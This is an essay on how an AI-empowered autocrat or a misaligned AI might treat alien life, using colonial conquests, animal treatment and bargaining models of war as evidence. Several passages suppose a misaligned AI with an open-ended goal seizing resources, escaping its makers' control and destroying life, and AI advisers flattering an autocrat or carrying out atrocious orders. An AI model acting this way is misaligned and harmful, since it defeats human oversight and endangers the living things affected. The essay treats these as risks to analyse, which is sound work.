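An autocrat would see aliens mostly through his AI systems, which would find them, describe them to him and carry out his orders. In an interview introduced in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill compares one extreme of AI character to a hammer, which does not resist whether its owner hits a nail or someone's head. The other extreme is an AI with goals entirely its own, and MacAskill thinks the interesting question is where AI should fall between the two. An autocrat would have strong reason to choose AI that does whatever he orders.

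Human officials sometimes resist an autocrat's orders. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in March 1945, Speer worked to obstruct the order. AI replacements would have far fewer qualms, as Davidson argues in the AXRP interview. If the autocrat flew into a rage and ordered them to destroy an alien city, they might do it before he calmed down. AI advisers that had learned to please him might also agree with his worst ideas and work out how to improve them.

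Advisers could still reduce the harm he did without disobeying him. They could point out that he would give up almost nothing by sparing a living planet, or offer him a harmless substitute for what he wanted. If he wanted worshippers, for example, he might accept convincing puppets that felt nothing. A substitute would probably work less well on a sadist who knew it felt nothing, since *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether their victims really suffer.

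An autocrat's advisers would have the most influence on questions where he had no opinion. Few autocrats will have thought much about microbes on distant planets, and one with other priorities might accept whatever his AI recommended. If its developers had taught it to value living things before he took power, and he had never bothered to remove that value, it could recommend leaving the microbes alone and still obey every order he gave.

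## Who did the harm when stronger societies on Earth met weaker ones?

All the predictions so far about how either ruler would treat weaker aliens come from reasoning about motives. History offers a rough check, because stronger societies on Earth have often met weaker ones. The stronger side was sometimes a king, sometimes a company or an elected government, and once a few hundred armed refugees. Comparing these cases helps separate the effects of the ruler, the motive and the difference in strength.

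### Spanish America: disease, forced labor and a king's orders

When Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, perhaps 30 or 40 million people lived there, according to the demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2005) in *La catastrofe non era un destino*. By the early 1600s, fewer than 10 million were left. Some scholars put the 1492 population at about 100 million, and local estimates vary even more. Lovell (2020), in *Columbus and COVID-19*, collects estimates for Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) that range from 60,000 to 8 million, although the scholars who made them used essentially the same documents. Estimates for central Mexico range from 4.5 million to 25.2 million. If about 1.1 million people remained there in 1605, as the historians who made the highest estimate calculated, the population had fallen by between 76 and 96 percent.

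Most scholars mainly blame disease. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other illnesses that Europeans brought. An Aztec account describes a plague that lasted 70 days in the capital, Tenochtitlán, while the Spaniards were in a nearby city. Many people starved in their beds because everyone else was too sick to feed them. Lovell thinks smallpox was the main reason the city fell in 1521.

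But disease alone can't explain why some peoples fared so much worse than others. In *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006), Livi Bacci writes that the Taíno of the Caribbean were nearly extinct before the first smallpox epidemics reached them in 1518. In Peru, civil wars caused most of the decline during the first 20 years of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Lovell cites two historians who think smallpox reached Hispaniola in 1493, with a sick Taíno returning from Spain. If they are right, the Taíno are poor evidence against disease as the main cause, but Peru and Paraguay still suggest Spanish rule mattered too.

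*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* calls the two explanations the "Virgin Soil" and "Black Legend" hypotheses. The first stresses that Native people were especially susceptible to the new diseases. The second stresses war, killing, poor sanitation and falling births, with disease as one cause among several. The two are hard to separate because hungry and overworked people are more likely to die of an infection.

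King Charles I of Spain tried to stop some of the abuse. Many conquistadors held encomiendas, grants that entitled them to labor and tribute from particular Native communities. Charles issued the New Laws in 1542 after lobbying by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, a former encomienda holder. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, forbids enslaving Indians for any reason, even rebellion. Encomiendas would revert to the Crown when their holders died. Officials had to close the pearl fisheries if they could not prevent deaths among the divers, because the king valued the divers' lives above his profits. Charles also had a selfish reason for these laws, since they would transfer power from the settlers to him.

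The settlers fought back. Blasco Núñez Vela, the viceroy who took the laws to Peru, raised an army, but before it could fight, his own side betrayed him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped and fought the rebels, who defeated and executed him, according to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*. Burkholder's *New Laws of 1542* explains that the viceroy of New Spain, which included Mexico, avoided a revolt by not enforcing the parts of the laws that settlers hated most. In 1545, Charles gave in and let settlers pass on their encomiendas for another generation.

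Charles was a powerful monarch who wanted less harm than his subjects did, but he had to rely on them to carry out his orders. An autocrat with obedient AI could easily have enforced the New Laws, or cruel ones. He would also have had less reason than Charles to protect the Indians, because living Indians paid Charles tribute, and a ruler whose machines did all the work would not need it.

### The Banda Islands: a people in the way of a monopoly

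In the early 1600s, nearly all the world's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company wanted to be the only buyer. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes a 1616 treaty in which the Bandanese agreed to sell all their nutmeg to the company, but English merchants kept trading there. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded.

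The Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* reports that most of the dead had fled to the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship. The company tortured and executed 44 chiefs it suspected of plotting to kill Coen, and deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta. It then divided the nutmeg gardens among planters, who used mostly slave labor and had to sell their crop to the company.

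A common estimate is that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and only 1,000 survived it. But Coen's soldiers did not necessarily kill all of the other 14,000, because an unknown number left by boat. Histori Bersama's *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda* recounts that a raja led one group away and that their descendants still live on the Kei Islands.

Coen may have wanted revenge as well as a nutmeg monopoly. Years earlier, he had seen Bandanese lure a Dutch commander and 27 others into a trap and kill them, according to an article that Histori Bersama translated. The same article says he believed the company could get the monopoly only by expelling and eliminating the Bandanese. His anger may have made this plan easier to accept, but the plan also served the company's business.

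Some company officials opposed Coen's methods elsewhere in the region. *Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) quotes Artus Gijsels, an official on Ambon, who complained that keeping out Asian traders had raised the price of a load of rice from 20 reals or less to 50 or 60. Gijsels thought God would not bless such usury, but his criticism had little effect on company policy. The directors in the Netherlands had already chosen Coen as governor-general over Laurens Reael, who favored better relations with local rulers. Even Gijsels thought the war against the Bandanese was necessary and called them a "heap of scoundrels".

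### The Congo: one man and his rubber

Leopold II was king of Belgium and, from 1885, sole ruler of the Congo Free State. He shared power with an elected parliament in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo by decree, answered to no parliament there, and never visited it.

Leopold claimed all the land that Africans did not obviously live on or farm, including forests full of wild rubber. Demand for rubber soared in the 1890s, and his officials and the companies he licensed made villagers collect it. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber, and burned villages that resisted. Officers often demanded a severed hand for every bullet fired, to prove that soldiers had not wasted ammunition. Some soldiers therefore cut hands off living people to make up the number.

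Nobody counted the Congo's population until the 1920s, so estimates of the loss range from about one million people to more than ten million. Murder was only one cause. Villagers who spent their days gathering rubber could not grow enough food, and many fled into the forest. Sleeping sickness and smallpox spread, and fewer children were born.

Leopold wanted money, and there is little sign that he hated the Congolese. The difference between his rule in Belgium and in the Congo suggests that an unrestrained ruler can do great harm even without hatred. But Belgians were his own people, and he might have treated them better than Africans even without a parliament. A closer comparison is the French Congo, across the river, where an elected government in Paris licensed companies to collect rubber in much the same way. The historian Adam Hochschild cites an estimate that the population of the rubber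 forests there also fell by about half.

Leopold lost the Congo because people outside his control exposed the abuses there. Missionaries photographed mutilated villagers, the British consul Roger Casement published a report in 1904, and campaigners in Britain and the United States made the colony an international scandal. Belgium took it over in 1908. Forced labor continued, though the worst abuses became less common.

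### California: settlers who could vote

In *Democracy and Ethnic War*, the sociologist Michael Mann (2000) puts California's Native population at 310,000 in 1769, when the Spanish missions arrived. It had halved by 1848, when the gold rush began to bring large numbers of American settlers, and was only 31,000 by 1860. It therefore fell by about 0.9 percent a year before 1848 and 12.5 percent a year from then until 1860.

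Mann attributes about 60 percent of the deaths to disease, 30 percent to hunger and malnutrition, and 10 percent to deliberate killing, which was more common after 1850. Colonizers also contributed to the deaths from disease and hunger. Missions and reservations crowded Native people together with too little food, and settlers hunted down those who fled. Settlers also knew how diseases spread and rarely tried to stop epidemics to which they were immune.

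White men could vote in the new state, and many of them wanted the Indians gone. The legislature raised $1.1 million to pay volunteer militias, and the governor declared that a war of extermination would go on until the Indians were extinct. Mann finds no protest movement on the Indians' behalf comparable to the movement against slavery.

He also notes that killings increased when rule passed from the Spanish Crown and the missions to American settlers. But Mexico ruled California for more than 25 years in between, and self-government arrived with the gold rush. The non-Native population rose from around 14,000 in 1848 to about 380,000 in 1860. That many armed newcomers might have killed about as many people under a king, unless he had enough soldiers to stop them.

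### The Moriori: conquest without a state

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand. In late 1835, around 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived on a European ship they had commandeered. No government had sent them. They had lost their own lands in wars with other Māori and wanted a safe place with plenty of food.

About 1,700 Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, nearly two for every Māori newcomer, and both peoples had the same Polynesian ancestors. But the Māori had muskets and years of experience in war, while the Moriori had followed a law against killing for centuries. Moriori leaders met and decided to offer peace and share what they had rather than fight. The Māori attacked before hearing the offer. They killed perhaps 300 people, enslaved the rest and forbade them to marry one another. By 1862, after years of slavery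 and disease, only 101 Moriori were alive. Britain had annexed the islands in 1842 but did not end the slavery until the 1860s.

### Did democracy make settlers more murderous?

*The Dark Side of Democracy* (Mann, 2005) examines ethnic cleansing, the removal of an ethnic group from territory that another group claims. Several of its cases are colonies. Mann writes, "The more settlers controlled colonial institutions, the more murderous the cleansing." He calls this the most direct relationship he has found between democratic regimes and mass murder. Kings and their governors, along with Catholic and some Protestant churches, tended to treat Native people less harshly than settlers did.

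His explanation starts with what "rule by the people" means. A king can rule many peoples and usually wants subjects, whatever language they speak. Settlers who want the people to rule must decide who the people are. If they define "the people" as Europeans, everyone else is an obstacle to their rule. The danger to Native people grows when settlers want land and have little use for Native workers.

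Mann thinks stable democracies are now less likely to commit mass murder than either authoritarian or newly democratizing countries. He also says a government can't be a democracy while it is carrying out murderous cleansing, because it is denying rights to some of the people it rules.

His critics think the link to democracy is weaker than the book's title suggests. The sociologist Dylan Riley, in *Democracy's Graveyards*, notes that the Ottoman Empire, Nazi Germany and an authoritarian government in Rwanda carried out the best-known genocides. He accepts that California's record is striking, but argues that the Spanish in Mexico had a reason to preserve the society they conquered that was unrelated to monarchy. It was a complex society, and they needed local allies to control its wealth. As a counterexample, Riley cites the Russian tsar's armies, which deported huge numbers of Circassians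 and Chechens from the Caucasus in the 1860s.

Martin Shaw (2006), in his *Review of Mann, The Dark Side of Democracy*, argues that Mann puts too much weight on politics and too little on war, since most genocides happen during wars and armed forces usually carry them out. Conversi (2006), in *Demo-skepticism and genocide*, objects that Mann reduces democracy to majority rule. By a fuller definition that includes minority rights, settler California was hardly a democracy, because its Native inhabitants had almost no rights.

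The German colony of South West Africa, now Namibia, supports both sides. According to Mann, many settlers there wanted to get rid of the Herero people, while the governor and the missionary churches were more moderate. About 80,000 Herero lived there before they rose against German rule, and only 15,000 were alive by 1915. But Germany's colonial army carried out the genocide, as an article in the London Review of Books notes. Its commander, who answered to the emperor, had soldiers drive the Herero into a waterless desert. A missionary society later pressed the government in Berlin to stop.

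Mann's finding about colonies holds up best as a claim about who stood to gain. Settlers got the land when Native people died or left, while a distant king might lose taxpayers. Distance did not make a ruler gentler when he was the one profiting, as Leopold was.

### Peoples whom governments leave alone

North Sentinel Island belongs to India, which could easily conquer it. Its inhabitants hunt with bows and number perhaps 50 to 200. India forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometers of the island. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, India did not punish them.

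Other islanders in the same archipelago fared worse. The British built a prison colony on Great Andaman in 1858, when the local tribes had several thousand people. Disease and violence killed nearly all of them, and their descendants now number a few dozen.

Brazil has a similar policy for isolated peoples in the Amazon, and official records list about 114 such groups, according to *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent*. Officials once sought them out and offered them gifts. Since 1987, the government has generally avoided contact unless a group seeks it or faces serious danger.

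There is good evidence that contact is deadly. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) documents 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that all 238 surviving Indigenous populations it examined in Brazil had suffered heavy losses during or soon after contact. Most were growing again within ten years, but the study leaves out the peoples who died out completely.

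India gives up very little by leaving the Sentinelese alone. Their island covers about 60 square kilometers, roughly one part in 55,000 of India's land. Brazil gives up more by protecting its isolated peoples, because their forests contain timber and gold. Illegal loggers and miners keep entering these forests, and the government cannot always stop them, much as Charles could not control his settlers.

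### Was it power, the ruler or the motive?

These cases are too few and too varied for a statistical test, but they can show where a simple explanation fails.

| Case | Who made the decisions | What they wanted | Rough loss of local population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, 1518–1605 | Conquistadors and a distant king | Labor, tribute and precious metals | 76–96%, mostly from disease |
| Banda Islands, 1621 | A trading company | A nutmeg monopoly | 93%, including people who fled |
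| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | One man | Rubber and ivory | Perhaps a tenth to a half |
| Chatham Islands, 1835–1862 | About 900 armed migrants | A place to live, and slaves | 94% |
| California, 1848–1860 | Settlers and politicians they elected | Gold and land | 80% |
| North Sentinel Island today | An elected government | Almost nothing | None known |

A large gap in power makes harm possible, but it doesn't predict how much harm follows. The gap between India and the Sentinelese is the widest in the table, yet India does them no known harm. The Māori had only a modest technological advantage over the Moriori and nearly wiped them out. Power does make killing easier. Mann argues that mass murder can happen when the stronger side believes it can remove the weaker with little physical or moral risk, and his examples include North America, Australia and the Circassians. But the stronger side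 must also want something it can get by removing the weaker one.

The evidence on autocracy is mixed. Leopold devastated the Congo as an autocrat, but elected governments presided over similar losses in French rubber country and worse ones in California. Charles tried to protect Native people from settlers who had far less power than he did. Elections may restrain how a government treats its voters, but the people in greatest danger in these colonies could not vote. Weaker aliens would not have a vote under any government on Earth. The danger of autocracy is that the outcome depends on one person. Leopold could have ended the rubber quotas without asking anyone if he had cared about the Congolese as much as he cared about money.

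Most of these disasters began with greed for nutmeg, rubber, gold or land. Many of the deaths came from hunger, overwork and disease. In most cases the conquerors also felt contempt for their victims, which made it easier to take what they wanted. Settlers in South West Africa called Africans baboons, and a militia leader in Colorado justified killing Indian children by comparing them to lice.

Hatred can kill even when there is little to gain. During the Second World War, the Nazis murdered about six million Jews, including workers they badly needed, and tied up trains the army could have used. Riley notes that many mass killings of the past 150 years went far beyond any rational military or economic calculation. So we can't conclude from the colonial cases that greed kills more people than hatred overall, though they do suggest that a people can be almost wiped out without hatred.

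How conquerors treated people also depended on what they wanted from them. Conquerors who needed workers or taxpayers, as in Mexico and the Congo, had a reason to keep some of the people alive, though often in terrible conditions. Settlers who mainly wanted land, as in California, were better off if Native people disappeared.

### Which ruler does each case resemble?

A resource-seeking AI would be most like the Dutch East India Company on the Banda Islands. The company had one main goal and destroyed a people who stood in the way. It didn't need to hate them, whatever Coen himself felt. Officials who doubted Coen's methods could not change the policy. But the company needed human workers, so it brought in slaves, while an AI could use machines.

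California's settlers also resemble such an AI, because they mostly wanted the land and its resources. The AI could also cause deaths it didn't intend, as settlers did by bringing disease. Its probes might carry no germs, but a swarm of solar collectors could kill a planet's life by blocking its starlight. Like the settlers who let epidemics spread, the AI would probably know what was happening.

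Leopold's position was closest to that of an AI-empowered autocrat. Agents far away carried out his orders, and he never had to see the results. His motive, though, was much like a misaligned AI's. Charles shows that an absolute ruler can also want to protect people he has never met. The Moriori case is closer to a takeover by a small group, in which a few hundred people with better weapons can decide the fate of a larger population, even one that offers them peace. If an autocrat acted out of hatred, the Nazis would be a better guide to his conduct than any colonial ruler.

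Neither ruler would need alien labor or taxes, and both would be free of most of the people who restrained rulers in the past. Las Casas lobbied his king, missionaries brought photographs out of the Congo, and a British consul reported on Leopold to a government he did not control. A ruler with lasting control of Earth would have no foreign governments there to embarrass him, and he could silence any missionary or journalist who objected. If he used machines to reach a planet in another galaxy, there might be no human witnesses to what happened there.

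## Can the history of conquest on Earth be applied to aliens?

In a 2010 television documentary, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against contact with aliens. According to UPI (2010), he expected a visit from them to go much as Columbus's landing in America went for the people who already lived there. The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?* reported that he repeated the comparison in an online film in 2016. That year he also helped announce Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny probes to the nearest stars, which would make humans the visitors.

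### Who plays Columbus?

People who compare alien contact with colonial history usually assume humans would be the weaker side. The geographer Jared Diamond wrote in 1999 that aliens might treat us as we have treated unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, which has included killing them, enslaving them and stuffing them for museums. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman quote Diamond in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), but they think most writers settle on one scenario too quickly. They list many ways contact could help humanity, harm it or leave it much as it was.

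Some of the harms on their list are deliberate. Selfish aliens might enslave humans or press a religion on them. Aliens who valued all lives equally might still destroy humanity if its resources could support more lives elsewhere, or if they feared that humans would spread and wipe out others. The accidental harms include diseases, invasive species and machines that escape their makers' control. Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that a long list of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. They also leave out what humans might do to aliens, though they suggest that imagining aliens is partly a way of imagining what humans could become. The table reverses the roles in some of their scenarios.

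| What aliens might do to humans | The same thing with Earth's ruler as the visitor | Which ruler it fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Spread their beliefs, or keep humans for entertainment | Convert aliens or exhibit them | Autocrat |
| Expand as fast as they can sustain, using up whatever they reach | Take every star, inhabited or not | AI with an open-ended goal, or a zealot |
| Replace humans with something they value more | Clear a planet to make room for paperclips or happy people | AI with an open-ended goal, or a zealot |
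| Strike first at a species that may become dangerous | Kill a civilization before it can build starships or AI | Either |
| Lose control of an AI | The AI reaches aliens whom its makers never meant to harm | Misaligned AI |
| Lose control of self-replicating probes | Breakaway colonies destroy life that the ruler wanted to spare | Either |

Baum and colleagues took their scenario of an AI escaping its makers from writing about AI risk, not from colonial history. They class it as an accident because the makers meant no harm. The scenarios that most resemble past conquests, such as forced conversion, fit an autocrat better than a misaligned AI.

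Some scholars had already considered humans as the visitors. In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signals from alien civilizations, asked four scholars of Indigenous studies what scientists should know about making contact. Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) replied in *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* that all life has a right to refuse contact, and that whoever seeks contact must protect the other side from disease and disruption. One of the four, Kim TallBear, recalled that some of the scientists talked among themselves during the group's presentation, according to Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022). Another member, David Shorter, complains in *Redefining "Intelligent Life" in Settler Science* that the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about colonizing aliens, or being colonized by them, without mentioning what Indigenous people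 think of colonialism.

The comparison is stronger in one respect when humans are the visitors. Hawking had to guess that unknown aliens would behave like the Spaniards. Here the unknown aliens are the victims, and the conqueror is a human autocrat, who belongs to the same species as the Spaniards.

### Famous cases and winners' accounts

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning thinks comparisons with Columbus or Cortés are probably useless and may do harm. In a chapter of Vakoch's *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013), she cites the writer Michael Michaud's observation that optimists and pessimists about alien contact each pick the historical cases that suit them. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), she had already noted that scientists who search for alien civilizations tend to rely on a single case, whereas an anthropologist would compare many cultures.

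Some cases were milder. When Australians reached the peoples of highland New Guinea in the 1930s, the meeting disrupted local life enormously but did far less damage than earlier meetings elsewhere, partly because colonial doctors and officials managed it better. People remember Banda and the Congo because so many died there, so the famous cases can't be used to estimate how often such meetings end in disaster. But the selection of dramatic cases can't explain everything, because Hamilton and colleagues found heavy losses in every population they examined in Brazil, and they had not picked those populations for being dramatic.

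Denning also distrusts the historical records. Early European accounts claimed that dog-headed cannibals lived on American islands. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, atlases of archaeology gave at least half their coverage to Europe and the Near East and only 13.5 percent to the Americas. Scholars have only recently combined oral history, archaeology and Native writing into fuller accounts of what happened when Europeans and Native peoples met.

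Those accounts undermine a popular story in which an advanced civilization meets a backward one and inevitably wins. Denning insists that Europeans won the Americas because epidemics killed so many people, and that superiority had nothing to do with it. The evidence from Peru doesn't fully support this, since war did much of the early damage there. She is more convincing when she points out that the defeated nations did not disappear, and that their cultures and politics still matter today. With aliens, though, the popular story might come true, because a planet-bound civilization would have no chance against a ruler who commanded a Dyson swarm.

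The historian Steven Dick, also writing in Vakoch's collection, is more hopeful about such comparisons. He agrees that they can't predict the future but thinks they can suggest possibilities if they are neither so general that they mean nothing nor so specific that they mislead. In *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, Harrison (2015) cites Dick's view that a precedent's value depends on how closely it matches the event. By that standard, it is reasonable to infer from colonial history that powerful newcomers often ruin people who have something they want, but it would be a mistake to use a death rate from Mexico to estimate deaths on a planet in Andromeda.

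### What would be different in space?

Disease killed more Native Americans than weapons did, but germs from Earth would probably not infect aliens. Baum and colleagues point out that alien germs might be unable to infect humans because they evolved separately, and the same reasoning applies to Earth's germs and aliens. If a germ did take hold, it could be devastating, since nothing on the planet would have any resistance. But a small machine need not carry germs. The lower risk of disease suggests that aliens would suffer less harm than Native Americans did, especially unintended harm, though runaway machines could still spread through an ecosystem like an invasive species.

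Conquerors on Earth belonged to the same species as the people they conquered. They could learn each other's languages and have children together, and in 1537 Pope Paul III declared that Indians were true human beings whom Christians must not enslave. Nobody could argue that aliens are human, so an autocrat would have one less reason to show them mercy. He would also have fewer old grudges against them. A misaligned AI would not be human itself, so this difference would change little for it.

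Either ruler might fail to recognize that something was alive, or decide that it didn't matter. Atalay and colleagues suggest that scientists should presume a thing is alive until they have evidence that it isn't. A scholar in Scientific American's *Cultural Bias Distorts the Search for Alien Life* warns that ideas such as "intelligence" and "civilization" are closely tied to racism and genocide. A ruler who promised to spare only intelligent aliens could still decide what counted as intelligence.

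Neither ruler would need aliens for food or work. Baum and colleagues expect any society that can cross interstellar space to have machines and artificial food that meet both needs. The conqueror would then have no motive for most slavery, but also one less reason to keep the conquered alive, so aliens would probably suffer less but be more likely to go extinct. An autocrat might still want aliens for amusement. Baum and colleagues cite the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. Some aliens might have a similar talent and not know it is unusual.

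The gap in power would be far larger than any in colonial history. Cortés needed tens of thousands of Native allies to take Tenochtitlán, and some of them won privileges in return. A ruler with self-replicating machines would need no allies among the aliens, who would have nothing to bargain with. This would make the aliens easier to kill, but the ruler would also have less to fear from sparing them. Colonists often killed because they feared an attack, while India can ignore the arrows of the Sentinelese.

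Settlers in California wanted the valleys where Native people lived. Most star systems, by contrast, are probably uninhabited, so a ruler with limited wants could take the empty ones and leave the others alone. William Lempert, a member of the Indigenous studies group, writes that some enthusiasts for private spaceflight call such expansion "moral colonialism" because it would displace no Indigenous people. Lempert suspects that the old desire for territory and resources is behind it. Colonizers have often declared land empty when people were living there, as Britain did in Australia. Empty systems would mainly delay the harm from a ruler with an open-ended goal, who would eventually reach the inhabited ones too.

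Neither the autocrat nor the misaligned AI would face campaigners like those who helped to end Leopold's rule in the Congo, which suggests they would do more harm. But the public sometimes favors cruelty, as when many voters in California wanted Native people gone, and a ruler who depends on nobody can ignore those demands too.

On Earth, disease and competition for land destroyed many peoples whom some of their conquerors would have preferred to keep alive. If a ruler faced neither of those pressures and had no allies, workers or voters to consider, the fate of aliens would depend much more on what the ruler wanted than the fate of conquered peoples usually did.

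### Would an AI trained on human writing act like a conqueror?

Some of the harm in colonial history came from human feelings such as contempt, pride and love of rank. An autocrat could have all of these, so colonial history is direct evidence of how he might act, although he would be an unusual human in an unusual position. Much of the harm also came about because one side wanted something, the other side was living on it, and taking it was easy. Any agent could end up in that situation, including an AI with no feelings. Instrumental convergence is already a reason to expect an AI to take what it wants, and the Banda Islands add only an example of what can follow.

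An AI that had absorbed human motives from human writing would be more like the autocrat. It would have learned from Cortés's letters and slanted histories like those Denning describes, but also from las Casas and modern critics of empire. It would also have read many stories about alien invasions. Lempert argues that nearly all Western science fiction about aliens assumes either that they will kill us or that we should kill them, and he sees this as colonial violence projected onto other beings.

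Colonial history is evidence about an AI's character only if the AI has adopted the motives of the people it read about, and that would need separate evidence. An AI could know how conquerors behaved without wanting what they wanted, just as historians of the Spanish conquest have read letters from the period for decades without coming to share the conquistadors' aims.

### Are animals a better comparison?

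How humans treat animals may be a better guide than how they have treated each other, and Diamond included chimpanzees and gorillas alongside unfamiliar humans in his comparison. Animals belong to other species, they can't vote or negotiate, and people have overwhelming power over them. The same would be true of most weaker alien life. The treatment of animals is evidence of how a human autocrat might behave toward other species, and it is also an example of what happens to creatures when a far more capable agent, such as a misaligned AI, has other priorities.

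Lempert calls the human record with dolphins and great apes disastrous, and thinks both will probably be extinct in the wild within decades. That is too pessimistic about dolphins, since some species are numerous, but every great ape species except our own is endangered.

How animals fare depends largely on what people want from them, and very little of the harm people do to them involves hatred. Sailors and fur hunters ate Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, to extinction by 1768, 27 years after Europeans discovered it. People also eat chickens, but they breed them by the billion and keep most of them in miserable conditions. Mountain gorillas have increased in number, partly because tourists pay to see them. Other species lose their homes to farms and roads, and Baum and colleagues note that people have sometimes not realized a species was there until it was gone.

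The comparison with animals also has weaknesses. Humans evolved eating animals and still need land to grow food, but neither a human autocracy nor a misaligned AI would have to eat aliens. Unlike gorillas, an alien civilization could also explain what it wanted once someone had worked out its language. Colonial history therefore remains useful for thinking about alien civilizations, while the treatment of animals on Earth is a better guide to the fate of alien animals.

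Neither comparison helps much with microbes. Hawking himself expected most alien life to resemble microbes or small animals, according to the Associated Press's *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010). On Earth, people constantly kill microbes without a thought. Yet NASA baked its two Viking landers before sending them to Mars in 1975, to avoid carrying living germs there. It did this more to protect the search for life than out of kindness to anything living on Mars.

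### What may fairly be inferred

The history of conquest is better evidence about the autocrat than about the AI. People under many kinds of government have ruined weaker peoples and other species when they wanted something from them or the places where they lived. Anyone who expects a human ruler to treat aliens well should be able to say what would make him different, such as a real interest in alien life or no use for anything the aliens have.

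Even a well-meaning autocrat could do great damage. Sonya Atalay, an archaeologist in the Indigenous studies group, points out that good intentions led to disaster in the Americas when people didn't think carefully enough about the effects. An autocrat who wanted to help an alien species would first have to find out what harms it, and might be in too much of a hurry to do so.

At most, the history of conquest supports the claim that a misaligned AI would endanger living things if it wanted the matter or energy they depend on and had no reason to hold back. This history cannot show whether the AI would be more dangerous to them than an autocrat, because every conqueror in it was human.

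## Which ruler would more likely fight aliens as strong as itself?

Most of the conquerors in the colonial cases attacked people who could do them little harm. A peer civilization could badly harm either ruler, and a war would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over, so they would usually do better to divide it peacefully. But powers of similar strength have often fought on Earth, and some of their reasons would apply more to one ruler than to the other.

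### Why equals usually have a deal to make

Suppose Earth's ruler and an alien civilization have to divide 1,000 galaxies, and neither has any others. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 percent of the galaxies' value and leave the loser with nothing. Each side can therefore expect half of 800 galaxies, or 400, from fighting. If the ruler takes anything between 400 and 600 and the aliens take the rest, neither side would do better by going to war.

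*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a model like this one. If a war would destroy a share d of the prize, a side with a chance p of winning will accept no less than p(1 − d) of the prize in a peaceful deal. The two sides' minimum shares add up to 1 − d, so whenever fighting would destroy anything, a peaceful deal can give both sides more than their minimum.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders would fail to reach such a deal. One reason is private information. If each side has a secret weapon and thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 560 galaxies, but there are fewer than 1,120 to share. They could show each other their weapons, but this would help the enemy prepare for them. A weak side also has reason to bluff, so neither can rely on the other's word.

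Fearon's next reason is that neither side may be able to trust the other's promises. Suppose the aliens are growing stronger and will soon have a 90 percent chance of winning. They could then force the ruler down to 80 galaxies, whatever the two sides had agreed. Fighting now is worth 400 galaxies to the ruler, so the ruler may attack at once, even though both sides would prefer a treaty they could rely on.

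The two sides might also fight over something they cannot divide, such as a single holy planet. Fearon finds this explanation for war the weakest, because one side could take the planet and give the other something else, or they could draw lots for it. Powell argues that the problem is again trust. A lottery with the same odds as a war would destroy nothing, but the loser might refuse to hand the planet over.

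### Is defense really strong in space?

Nate Soares expects spacefaring aliens to trade with humans who have well-aligned AI, even if their goals are very different. By the time they met, both would probably have reached the limits of technology, and he doubts that a small amount of resources would be enough to destroy a civilization that held many galaxies. He guesses that many aliens would trade only grudgingly and would kill humans if humans were weaker. His prediction of peace therefore depends heavily on how well each side could defend itself.

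Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who is not a physicist, tested this by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilization that uses the energy of its whole galaxy. An attacker in the Milky Way could use lasers to destroy a planet almost instantly and without warning. But the attacker would see Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could still hit stars and planets, because they move predictably, but habitats that change course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

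Fast projectiles could steer toward such habitats as they approached, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defender might see them coming. If a projectile crosses d light-years at a fraction v of the speed of light, a defender who sees the launch has d(1/v − 1) years to prepare.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of a laser's aiming information when the beam arrives | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Longest warning at 99% of light speed |
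|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, using a laser to blind its sensors and nudge it slightly off course. The projectile would then almost certainly fly on through empty space. An invasion fleet would be even easier to stop, because it would have to slow down and the defender could see its engines for thousands of years.

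Millidge concludes that attacking a prepared galaxy would use more resources than the attacker would gain, unless the attacker hates the defender or the defender has carelessly built everything around stars. To be prepared, the defender would have to scatter its people and computers and keep them moving, which would waste energy and slow down any thinking that depended on computers being close together.

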